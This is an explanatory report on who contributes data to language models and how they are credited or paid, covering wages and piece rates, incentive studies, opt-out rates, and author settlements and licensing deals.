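# Credit, Recognition and Payment for People Who Contribute Data to Language Models

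## Who supplies the data and what they can receive

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. The models learn from examples, and people supply a large part of this data. They write the articles and forum posts that developers collect, they compare and correct a model's answers, and they talk with chatbots in conversations that developers may later use for training. A contributor is anyone whose writing, speech, ratings or corrections go into building or testing a language model. Some contributors earn money. Others get their name on a publication, a badge, free use of a tool, or nothing, and many never find out that they contributed.

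### Where people come into training

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the basic training procedure with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned", which the model has to complete. The model's guesses are close to random at first. After each guess, the training software compares the prediction with the word the writer used. It then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the large set of numbers from which the model calculates its output, to make the right word a little more probable. The guesses improve over millions of sentences.

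Developers call this stage pre-training, and it uses more text than anyone could commission. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model's text data at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 7.5 trillion English words. A person writing a thousand words an hour would need nearly four million years of full-time work to produce that much. Other models generated some of the text.

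A model fresh from pre-training can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, people write good answers to sample requests, or read several of the model's answers and rank them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour answers like the preferred ones. This work is called annotation, which means writing, labelling, ranking or correcting examples for a model on request. It can take very few people. In *ChatGPT is Awesome and Scary*, the blogger nmvg used OpenAI's own documents to trace the sources of the first ChatGPT, and found that 40 labellers had worked on InstructGPT, the model whose training method ChatGPT followed. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI worked with experienced professionals who created examples of real-world knowledge work.

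Conversations with a chatbot can be used to train later models. OpenAI may train on what people type into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, depending on their settings. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages that Anthropic's own crawler fetched, licensed works, users' chats and coding sessions, and people's preferences between answers. It also lists "acquired physical texts", so people who have published only on paper may also be contributors.

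### What authors, annotators and users know, and whether they can refuse

For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. They describe meaningful participation as three steps, each of which depends on the one before. A person must know enough to decide, then have a real chance to agree or refuse, and then have agency, the capacity to shape what happens with the contribution. Authors, annotators and users get stuck at different steps.

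People whose existing text is used as training data often don't receive even the minimum that contributors can get. They wrote for readers, and nobody asked them about any other use. According to nmvg, the people who helped build ChatGPT include bloggers and anyone who edited English Wikipedia. Training for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, went through English Wikipedia 3.4 times but left out some of the filtered web crawl. The contributors also include people who only voted on Reddit, because OpenAI collected web pages that had earned at least three points there. Those voters had no way of knowing that they were selecting training data.

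It is hard for people to find out afterwards whether their work was used for training. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin has been grading them. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, published a month later, gives only kinds of site, such as "community and general-interest sites", so an author cannot use it to check whether a particular blog was included. People tend to learn by accident, like the commenter in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of complaints on social media, who had "only just found out" that two years of posts on a platform had gone into training.

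Website owners usually refuse crawlers by listing them in a file called robots.txt. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their crawlers follow these instructions, though Anthropic adds "where appropriate". Few sites opt out of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal*, checked 3.4 million sites in five Central European countries and found opt-out rates ranging from 0.70% among German sites to 3.82% among Czech sites.

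The remaining 96 to 99% have not necessarily consented. On web platforms that switch the opt-out on by default, 60 to 95% of sites carry it, compared with at most 2.1% where owners have to switch it on themselves. On the Czech list, such defaults account for 78% of all opt-outs. The figures therefore reflect software companies' default settings at least as much as writers' wishes. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a survey in which 90% of 212 members of the public and 64% of 76 AI researchers and professionals opposed training on copyrighted material without explicit consent. The survey recruited through mailing lists, social media and Reddit, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but only 4% of the public took the opposite view.

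Site owners also control robots.txt, so someone who posts on a forum cannot use it to opt out. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) add in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that an author cannot track down every copy of a work on other people's sites, and that an opt-out does not affect models already trained on it. If a developer then trains a new model on text that the old one generated, the original author's contribution is no longer visible at all. According to *terms.txt* (2026), even a site owner's rule against training can remove a small site from search, because more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots that serve several purposes at once.

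Annotators, by contrast, know that they are doing a task and have agreed to do it, but they often do not know whom it is for. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes platforms that advertise projects under nicknames, leave out the final client and require workers to sign non-disclosure agreements. Workers in Africa who took jobs from the contractor Appen unknowingly helped the United States military in this way. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* mentions Kenyan labellers for the platform Remotasks who did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, a supplier to large technology companies. Outsiders also struggle to learn who the clients are. The Dutch research organisation SOMO notes that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used.

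Annotators can turn down a task if they give up the pay for it, but they can't refuse it because of its purpose unless they know what that purpose is. Unpaid annotators may be better off in this respect, because people who join volunteer-led projects such as OpenAssistant and Aya, where most contributions are unpaid, at least know what they are helping to build.

Most chatbot users can opt out of having their chats used for training, but few know it. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. They found a clear way to opt out at every company except Amazon and Meta. Business customers' data is usually excluded by default. Anthropic's summary refers to users who choose to allow the use of their data,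 but King and colleagues class the policy that Anthropic announced in August 2025 as opt-out.

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the United Kingdom who used chatbots at least weekly. More than half (53.8%) did not know that their inputs could be used for training, and 14.1% knew that they could opt out. The survey dates from mid-2024, and awareness may have grown since. Knowing that they can opt out does not always help people decide whether to do so. One participant in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) did not know "enough about how AI models are trained to make an informed decision". IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* also describes a trade-off at Google between opting out and keeping the continuity of one's chats.

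### The possible rewards

Contributors can receive six broad kinds of reward. The table shows who provides each one, when it arrives, and whether the recipient can turn it into something else.

| Reward | Who provides it | When it arrives | Can the contributor exchange it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and piece rates: pay for time, or pay per item delivered | The developer, or a contractor or platform working for it | Soon after the work, sometimes only once a checker approves it | Yes, for anything money buys |
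| Royalties and dividends: payments that recur with use, or shares of a common pool | A developer, often through a publisher or other licensor; for a dividend, a company fund or a government | Long after the writing, and possibly for years | Yes, for anything money buys |
| Credit: naming a person as source or author | Organisers of a dataset, publishers, or the operator of an AI product that shows its sources | On publication, or each time an answer cites the work | Indirectly, through a CV, a reputation or new readers |
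| Recognition: badges, ranks, awards, thanks | A community and the platform that hosts it | During the work or shortly after | Seldom outside that community |
| Rewards in kind: a useful service, result or experience in place of money | The company or project that runs the service | Usually at once, during use | Hardly ever; its worth lies in using it |
| A say in how the data are used | Whoever controls the dataset, or a law that binds them | Ideally before collection, and for as long as the data stay in use | Not directly, but it gives a group something to bargain with |

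Royalties and dividends share a row because both are paid after people's data has been used. A royalty recurs with the use of a work, or of a model trained on it. Tying it to a work's effect on a model would require data attribution, which means estimating how much each training example influenced the output. A data dividend avoids that measurement by paying many people from a shared pool. nmvg points out that most models would be nearly unchanged if one person's data disappeared, although they could not exist without everybody's. Payment in proportion to individual influence would therefore come to almost nothing for most authors, which is the case for skipping the measurement. For the same reason, a person who withholds data alone has little power to win a say, so nmvg argues for withholding it collectively.

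The table has no row for enjoyment of the task, because nobody gives it to the contributor. Intrinsic motivation is the drive to do something because it is interesting, enjoyable or felt to be worthwhile, as when people do a crossword on the train. Crowding out is a fall in voluntary motivation caused by an outside reward, usually money. Suppose someone drives an elderly neighbour to the shops each week as a favour, and the neighbour starts insisting on paying five euros. After a while the favour feels like a badly paid taxi job, and the driver starts making excuses not to go.

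A selection effect is a difference in results that arises because different rewards attract different people. A choir that pays its members may sound better than one that does not because the money attracted trained singers, even if nobody's singing improved. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, observe that some of the best human data come from Wikipedia, Reddit and open-source communities, which do not pay, and recommend that data collectors rely mainly on intrinsic motivation and use money sparingly. They may be right, but the comparison with paid work cannot by itself show that the absence of pay made the difference, because Wikipedia's editors differ from workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, in who they are, what they work on and how long they can take.

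### Five tests of a reward

Whether a reward works depends on its goals, which include recruiting contributors, getting good data and keeping contributors active. The quality of data matters more than its volume. Santy and colleagues cite DataComp-LM, a large text-filtering effort that discards 99% of the text it starts with. A reward's effect on retention, the length of time contributors stay active after joining, can be quite different from its effect on the number who sign up.

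The fourth test, reach, is whether the reward attracts the groups whose language or judgement the model needs. An early Anthropic project had enough annotators, but they came from a narrow group. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose the values they train into models, all of them lived in the United States, 68% were white, about 80% were 45 or younger and more than 70% had a university education. Their preferences shaped what counted as a better answer for users everywhere.

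Fairness is the fifth test and the least settled, because people judge it by several standards at once: what contributors get for their effort, what others earn from it, and whether contributors knew their data would be used and could have refused. Neither generous payment nor a perfect consent form is enough on its own to meet all three.

One reward can pass some of these tests and fail others, because each test depends on a different feature of the reward. An offer of money recruits people, but how they work depends on what the money is for. Dias found that Brazilians who checked posts for Meta through Appen were offered about ten US cents a post, with a quota of forty an hour. That left about ninety seconds for each post, many of them on politics or devastating floods, and workers under that pressure used ChatGPT to classify the material. In many cases the money never came. The piece rate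 was enough to recruit workers, so it passed the first test, but it failed on quality and fairness.

Free use of a chatbot has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It attracts far more people than any company could pay, and they stay for as long as they find the tool useful. But the data come only from people who already use chatbots, who in Grosse and Ebert's survey were more often men, and the exchange is hard to call fair while most users don't know they are making one. The same reward can also suit some contributors better than others. A linguist can list a named credit on a CV, but someone who answers medical questions on a forum under a pseudonym may have good reason not to want one.

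## Wages and piece rates for new data

Pay persuades people to take on work they would otherwise ignore and to commit hours to it. A lawyer may explain one point of law to a stranger as a favour but will expect a fee for explaining forty by Friday. Pay also directs effort towards whatever the payer counts, which causes most of the trouble with piece rates. The Brazilians who checked posts for about ten cents each hurried, because the money rewarded speed.

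Suppose a translator can produce 20 careful sentences an hour or 60 careless ones. At ten cents a sentence, she earns $2 an hour by taking care and $6 by rushing. If a checker refuses to pay for bad sentences, she earns more by taking care only when the checker catches more than two thirds of them. An hourly wage removes the incentive to rush, since she earns the same either way, but it also removes the incentive to work quickly, so the employer bears the cost of slow days. A salary also covers time spent learning the job, asking a colleague, or waiting for the next batch. Under a piece rate, the worker bears all of these costs.

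### The case for paying contributors

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) contrasts two views of the data that people produce online. Technology companies treat it as capital, which people leave behind while they use free services and which earns profits for whoever collects it. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues would treat it as labour, for which the people who produce it should earn money.

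Supporters of paying for data expect payment to encourage people to supply more and better data. If AI takes over existing jobs, data work could provide new ones that people could take pride in. But a few large companies buy most of the data and can hold the price down, so contributors would need unions or similar bodies to bargain for them.

The incentive argument for payment is strongest for data that does not exist yet. A nurse who is paid can be persuaded to write a careful answer, but paying the author of a 2015 forum post cannot improve the post, so the case for paying that author has to rest on fairness. The incentive argument also assumes that buyers can recognise better data and will pay more for it. A buyer who can only count items may get more data of lower quality.

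Another argument for pay is that it lets more people take part. Someone with a salary and free evenings can translate sentences for nothing, but someone who works two jobs or looks after a sick parent often can't, however much they care about the language. Organisers who offer no pay will therefore hear mostly from people with time and money to spare. The usual reply is that pay attracts people who care only about money and can crowd out the goodwill of the rest. Pay can widen participation and still have these effects in the same project.

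### What the work pays

Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported on the pay of outsourced workers who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, still described Kenyan data workers as underpaid. By then, some other data work was well paid, because better models need more knowledgeable people to judge their output.

A computer can test code by running it. A financial analysis or an advertisement has no such automatic test, so developers pay professionals to write one. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a project on which several hundred people did this. They invented requests that a user might make, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours.

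The table gives recent rates at both ends of the market. The figures for low-paid work come from *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP published in Dawn, and *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States by the union Communications Workers of America. Recruiters advertised the highest rates, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting.

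| Who | Pay in US dollars | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Venezuelan labeller in Colombia | $0.05 to $0.25 a task | One worker's earnings, October 2025 | Dawn |
| Data workers in the United States | $15 an hour | Survey median | Communications Workers of America |
| Experts in biology, Malay, or coding in Spanish | $30 to $50 an hour | Listed rate, October 2025 | Dawn |
| Copywriters | From $45 an hour | Advertised rate, reported October 2026 | 凤凰网 |
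| Software engineers | Up to $120 an hour | Advertised rate, October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicists | Up to $170 an hour | Advertised rate, October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to $400 an hour | Advertised rate, October 2026 | PYMNTS |

Some piece rates are lower still. Dawn reports that Remotasks pays around one cent for tasks that can take several hours. Its owner, Scale AI, told AFP that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates, but that cannot be true of these tasks if Dawn's report is correct.

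Income depends on hours as well as rates. The American workers in the union's survey had a median of 29 paid hours a week, which at the median wage of $15 an hour comes to $435 a week, or $22,620 a year. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said they earned anything while they waited. Someone with the median wage and paid hours who also waits eight hours unpaid makes $435 in 37 hours, or less than $12 an hour. A quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance. A union has an interest in such results, and workers with complaints may have been more likely to respond, so the survey is better evidence that these conditions exist than of how common they are.

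Better-paid workers can run out of work too. 凤凰网 reports that Katya (a pseudonym) moved from journalism into content marketing, then lost that work to AI. She opened a copywriting advertisement but closed it because it looked suspicious. A few weeks later, still out of work, she was invited to apply to Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, and this time she applied and got a job. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. When the next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, she accepted it, attended an introductory meeting 45 minutes after signing, and worked until she had to sleep.

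About 30,000 people, including lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths, work for Mercor by the hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) puts the company's average pay at $110 an hour in October 2026, without explaining the calculation. The article also mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in one hour of data work as another contractor did in a week, and notes that advertisements do not show how regularly people find paid hours.

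Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) likens these recruiters to Uber, and the comparison fits the work's risk as well as its convenience. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the people who take the better-paid jobs include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, and new graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find other work. A high hourly rate may be generous for a radiologist with a full-time post, but someone in Katya's position might be better off with a steady $30 an hour than with $45 an hour that could end suddenly.

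### Whether higher pay buys better work

Mason and Watts's *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009) reports an early and much-cited test on MTurk. Workers sorted shuffled traffic-camera pictures into chronological order, and different groups earned different amounts per set. Workers who earned more per set completed more sets but were no more accurate. They also thought the work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than the others and had no extra reason to try hard.

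The method of payment did affect quality. In a second experiment, with word-search puzzles, Mason and Watts got better work for less money when they paid for each completed puzzle than when they paid for each word found. Workers paid by the word can skip the hard words, which they would have to find to complete a puzzle.

Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that bonuses for good work improve results on some tasks and not on others. The task has to be one where more effort produces better work. A proofreader can catch more errors by reading a page twice, but someone who doesn't know Finnish can't translate it better by trying harder. The bonus also had to be large enough for workers to notice, while the exact standard they had to reach mattered less. Even workers who weren't offered a bonus believed they might lose their pay if they did very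 badly, so ordinary pay on MTurk already depended partly on performance.

Both studies predate chatbots and used short tasks that paid small sums. They do not show what happens when a developer raises an attorney's rate from $100 to $400. At those rates, pay may mainly affect who applies.

### Pay per sentence in the Gondi project

*Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language* (Mehta, Diddee and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened when a project changed its method of payment halfway through. The researchers worked with CGNet Swara, a citizen journalism platform, to build a translation model for Gondi, a language of central and southern India with more than two million speakers and very little text online.

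At first the project did not pay its translators. In 2018 about 20 volunteers met for ten days and translated 230 children's books from Hindi, and the organisers covered only their travel, food and lodging. In 2020 people could translate at home through a phone app. Over four months 164 of them produced 17,756 sentences, but many gave up after a few, and six people did most of the translating.

In February 2021, the researchers began paying for each sentence sent over WhatsApp, to revive interest. Some of the most devoted translators spent more than ten minutes on one sentence and asked their neighbours for the right word. Others sent inaccurate translations and earned more. The careful translators saw this and withdrew. The researchers threw away nearly 12,000 sentences and stopped the payments.

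This is a real case of the translator's calculation above, with one effect that the calculation leaves out. A bad piece rate rewarded careless workers and also drove away careful ones, who had been willing to work for nothing but not while others profited from doing the work badly.

Mehta and colleagues went back to unpaid translation and recommended that projects without strict checks pay translators a fixed salary. They also advised partner organisations to make translation part of their employees' normal duties. After the relaunch, CGNet Swara's staff produced most of the translations, and most of the six heavy users of the earlier app had also been staff. The project is better evidence for salaries than for unpaid work, because much of its "volunteer" data came from people who already had a salary.

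Quality did not return to its earlier level after the payments ended. Three Gondi speakers scored samples from each stage out of 100, giving averages of 65.4 for the workshop translations, 58.6 for those from the app and 36.5 for those from WhatsApp. The WhatsApp sample came from sentences that the researchers had kept, so most of it was probably unpaid. People at the workshop had worked in groups of four or five and argued about words, while nobody supervised the translators on WhatsApp. Working with other speakers may have affected quality as much as payment did.

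Money helped the researchers reach more Gondi speakers. In a separate scheme, callers earned phone credit for correctly answering a recorded quiz in Gondi about voting. The scheme reached 557 people, most while the organisers were promoting it. Only about 8% of users were women, so a small payment did not remove every barrier to taking part.

### A piece rate with strict checks

Piece rates are less risky when the payer examines each item closely. For *SOOHAK* (2026), Son, Kim and colleagues collected mathematics questions that test language models. They paid between $36 and $3,623 for each question they accepted, depending on which models failed to solve it, and nothing for those they rejected. Contributors could choose payment, authorship or both. Two reviewers compared the contributor's solution to each question with the models' attempts and asked for corrections where they disagreed.

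Contributors chose their work accordingly. Five students submitted 434 questions, most of which only small models had got wrong. The five highest earners, mainly professors, submitted fewer but harder questions and made $68,000 in total. A hard question often took a day or more.

Son and colleagues wanted difficult mathematics but paid for questions that models got wrong. An original olympiad-style problem took a long time to write and seldom earned the top rate, because strong models could often solve it. Contributors found that they could earn money more reliably by drawing on obscure research papers, since the easiest way to write a question that models got wrong was often to pick a topic with little training data. Son and colleagues acknowledge this as a flaw in their incentives.

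### Paid workers who use chatbots

A chatbot makes careless work even faster, and its output often gets past a checker. The Brazilians who had ninety seconds for each post used ChatGPT for this reason. The developer then pays for a person's judgement but receives another model's output, which defeats the purpose of annotation.

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked MTurk workers to summarise research abstracts. Using keystroke records and a program trained to recognise machine-written text, they estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated the share at about 30% when workers had no instructions about using language models. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making it harder to do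 so, for instance by blocking copy and paste, cut that share by about half. The machine-written summaries were good but resembled one another, which is a problem for anyone who wants varied human answers.

These figures are more than three years old and come from a single kind of task. Chatbots are now far better and much more widely used, so today's share may well be higher, although buyers have also become more suspicious. Son and colleagues made contributors sign a statement that they had written their questions without AI, and still had to ban several who submitted machine-written ones. They also invited the five most prolific students to their office to confirm that the questions were their own, a check that few buyers of ten-cent labels could afford.

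An hourly wage reduces the temptation to use a chatbot but does not end it. In the Communications Workers of America survey, more than half of the workers who had a target time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A worker who must meet such a target has much the same reason to use a chatbot as one paid by the item.

### Paid and unpaid editors of the same dataset

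*Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions* (Wallace, Massachi and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct recent comparison of paid and unpaid contributors. The researchers run Drafty, a public spreadsheet of computer science professors in the United States and Canada that anyone can edit without an account. It lists each professor's name, university, starting year and research field, and where they earned their degrees.

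For about six weeks in spring 2023, Drafty had two groups of users: 2,723 ordinary visitors, who received nothing for their edits, and 115 workers whom the researchers hired through Prolific, a platform for online tasks. The workers' jobs had an estimated length of 15 minutes and paid $8, $12 or $16 an hour, or about $2 to $4 per job. The researchers then checked 341 unpaid and 340 paid edits by hand.

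Of the unpaid edits, 96% were correct, compared with 76% of the paid ones. Both groups were 98% accurate on the professor's university. They differed most on the year the professor joined it, which can take a search through several web pages to find. Unpaid contributors got the year right 94% of the time and paid workers 50%. On the research field, which takes some knowledge of the subject, the figures were 96% and 63%. Paid workers confused artificial intelligence with machine learning, copied the wrong year from a professor's page, and in at least one case entered a professor who did not exist.

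Higher pay did not improve accuracy, which was 79% at $8 an hour, 76% at $12 and 73% at $16. Differences of that size could easily be chance. The result agrees with what Mason and Watts found 14 years earlier.

Wallace and colleagues also surveyed visitors and paid workers to learn what each group wanted from a task. Respondents had a one-in-four chance of a $25 gift card, and 121 gave usable responses. Each person chose one task from each of 20 imaginary pairs. The tasks varied in eight respects, including hourly pay, length, difficulty, who was asking, and whether the work looked interesting or would help others. The researchers used these choices to calculate how many points each feature added to or subtracted from a task's appeal.

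Both groups liked higher pay and shorter tasks. Paid workers cared most about pay, while unpaid contributors cared most about what the task was like and whom it would help. The points can also be converted to dollars. For unpaid contributors, cutting a task from 30 minutes to 15 added 4.5 points, and cutting the pay from $12 an hour to $8 took away 3.8. At that rate, 4.5 points are worth $4.74 an hour, so the 15-minute task would appeal to them as much as the 30-minute one even if it paid $4.74 an hour less. For paid workers the figure was $3.35. Making a dull $16 task interesting was worth $3.23 an hour to paid workers and the full $16 to unpaid contributors.

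Paid workers were open to doing a task with an AI system, but the unpaid contributors who had made only correct edits disliked that idea more than any other group did. They were also the keenest to work with other people.

Much of the gap between paid and unpaid contributors could come from differences in who took part, rather than from payment making people careless. Unpaid contributors who took the survey rated their knowledge of computer science at 3.8 on average on a five-point scale, while the paid workers' averages ranged from 2.4 to 2.9. The unpaid contributors were also visitors who had come to use the list, often to find a supervisor or to study hiring, so they had their own reasons to want it to be accurate.

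The groups also did different work. Each paid worker had to find a professor missing from a particular university and fill in the whole row. Visitors chose what to edit and could skip anything they were unsure of. A student correcting her supervisor's research field, for example, would not have to look it up.

Within both groups, people who made only correct edits cared less about pay than the others did. This fits the idea that people do better work when it interests them. But as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, people who know a subject well may be both more interested in it and more often right. Separating these explanations would require offering money to a random half of Drafty's regular visitors and giving both halves the same rows to complete.

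The pay level also affected who took the job. Workers who took the $8 job cared more about helping strangers than those who took the $16 job, and Wallace and colleagues suggest that a lower but still fair wage may attract altruists. But low pay may also put off people who need the money. Half of the respondents in the $16 group used such earnings for bills and living costs, compared with 26% in the $12 group and 18% in the $8 group, though the groups were small. An organiser who lowers the wage to attract altruists may therefore mainly recruit people who don't depend on the pay.

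An older study, *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013), suggests that paid workers need not do worse than volunteers. Volunteers on the Planet Hunters project look for planets around distant stars by marking slight dips in a graph of a star's brightness, which occur when a planet passes in front of the star. The researchers gave the same kind of graphs to MTurk workers under several payment schemes. With a suitable scheme, the paid workers were about as accurate as the volunteers, and changing the scheme could trade accuracy for speed.

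A stranger with patience and a little training can spot a dip, but classifying a professor's research takes knowledge that most Prolific workers did not have. Someone who wants paid edits as good as Drafty's unpaid ones would probably do better to hire computer science students than to stop paying. AI developers follow the same reasoning when they offer a physicist $170 an hour.

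## Royalties, licence fees and dividends for existing work

A developer that wants a physicist's help next month has to offer a rate the physicist will accept. A writer whose book is already in the training data has less bargaining power, because the work is finished and the developer has a copy. The main reason to pay for finished work is fairness, although writers who expect money from later uses may also be more willing to write something new.

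There are four ways to pay authors for existing work used to train a model: the same sum for every work, a fee negotiated with the rights holder, a royalty based on how much each text influenced the model, or an equal dividend for everyone. A flat sum requires only a list of works and their owners. Nobody can yet reliably measure a text's influence on a model, as the royalty would require.

### A flat sum per book

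The best-known flat payment came from a lawsuit. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded pirated copies of their books. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that a federal judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026 to a $1.5 billion settlement, or about $3,000 per book.

Every title earns the same amount, regardless of its sales. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, the first instalment is $2,203.56 per title, about 70% of the total, so the full payment is roughly $3,150. By default, the author and publisher of a trade or university press book each take half, so a sole author can expect about $1,100 at first and $1,575 in all. Two co-authors would share the author's half, while a self-published author keeps the full payment.

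According to the administrator's website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments were expected in the week of 23 November 2026. Payments are delayed for titles whose claimants disagree about the split. The remaining 30% depends on Anthropic's last payment, which is due within 30 days of the company's stock market listing in mid-November.

The settlement compensates authors for piracy, not for training. In June 2025 William Alsup, then the judge in the case, ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an American doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. He ruled that acquiring pirated copies was not fair use. On that reasoning, a developer that buys a $20 paperback and trains on it owes the author nothing more. The ruling on training binds only the three authors who sued, so other American courts may decide differently.

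The money also doesn't reach most contributors, including bloggers and Wikipedia editors. Anthropic had taken millions of books from pirate sites, but the settlement covers 482,460. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and it had to have been registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Some authors lost their share because their publisher never filed the registration, and the Authors Guild reports that Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors for this mistake.

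A flat sum worked well as a way to reach people with books on the list. Authors or publishers claimed 91.3% of the titles, whereas the Authors Guild puts the usual rate in class actions at around 10%. A short picture book earns as much as a medical reference work that took ten years, which is an obvious ground for complaint, but ranking half a million books by merit or influence would have taken years and given every author a reason to appeal.

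### What authors receive under licences

In November 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its non-fiction authors an opt-in deal to license their books to an AI company. Publishers Weekly (2024) reports that the company, which Bloomberg identified as Microsoft, would pay $5,000 per book for three years of use, split equally between author and publisher. The Authors Guild welcomed the use of a separate agreement, under which the author's $2,500 did not count against the advance, which a publisher pays before publication and then recovers from royalties.

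The $2,500 is more than the roughly $1,575 a typical author will get from the Anthropic settlement, but it works out at only $833 a year. The author had no part in setting the price. According to the offer sent to the writer Daniel Kibblesmith, which Literary Hub published, several hundred authors had already agreed and individual negotiation was no longer possible. Kibblesmith, who would have had to share the money with his illustrator, refused.

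Academic authors have often had no choice about AI deals and received no money from them. The Bookseller reported in 2024 that the publisher Wiley expected $44 million from AI deals and gave its authors no way to opt out. Wiley said it would pay them under their existing contracts. Authors at another academic publisher, Taylor & Francis, complained that they were getting no extra payment from a $10 million deal with Microsoft.

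The Society of Authors, a British writers' union, argued in a comment piece in The Bookseller that publishers in AI licensing deals only pass on words that somebody else wrote, and should keep at most 20% of the income. Jane Friedman's *Bloomsbury notifies authors about AI licensing deal* describes an opt-in licence that pays authors a royalty of 20%. If that means 20% of the licence income, the publisher keeps 80%. The percentage matters less when a deal covers a whole catalogue, because each title may earn little. If a publisher licensed 40,000 titles for $10 million, or $250 per title, each title's authors would get $50 at a 20% share and $200 at an 80% share.

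Most authors have not been paid for AI training. Liang, Barrington and colleagues surveyed 419 members of the Australian Society of Authors in late 2024 for *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (2025). Fewer than 1% had been paid through a publisher, about 1% had been paid by another route, and 96% had not been paid. The survey is two years old, and the Anthropic settlement will have changed this for some writers.

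Liang and colleagues also asked authors what payment they would accept for the use of their existing work, and 79% said no sum would be enough. Among those who would agree for money, half wanted at least $1,000 per work, so the other half would have accepted less than HarperCollins offered.

British authors seemed more open to licensing than the Australians. In a survey of 13,574 members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, about 81% said they would welcome a collective licence, according to Publishers Weekly. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because a writer can support a good licensing system without wanting to take part. The British authors were responding to the idea of a licence, and attached conditions such as permission, fair payment and credit, whereas the Australians had to say whether they would let their own books be used.

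Small creators have few licences to sign. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) cites a deal between OpenAI and News Corp worth an estimated $250 million over five years, and points out that a blogger cannot negotiate a contract with every developer. The legal fees would be more than the blog could earn. In The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* (2026), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley describes licensing for training as largely limited to famous news sources and companies with a lot of content. Deals with online platforms generally pay the platform rather than the people who wrote the posts.

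Some projects promise their contributors a share of later revenue. *MM-Food-100K* (Dong, Muraoka and colleagues, 2025) describes one that collected food photographs with descriptions. It accepted 1.2 million items from more than 87,000 people in six weeks and paid them nothing up front. The organisers released about a tenth of the collection to the public and kept the rest to license. In August 2025, royalties for contributors were still only planned. The photographs were new work, but an author who accepted a royalty in place of a fee for existing work would run the same risk of earning nothing if nobody buys the data.

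### Why one text is worth little and all of them are essential

A model trained on 10,000 web pages about how to mend a bicycle tyre can explain how to do it too. Removing any one page from the training data would make almost no difference to the explanation, but removing all 10,000 might leave the model unable to give one.

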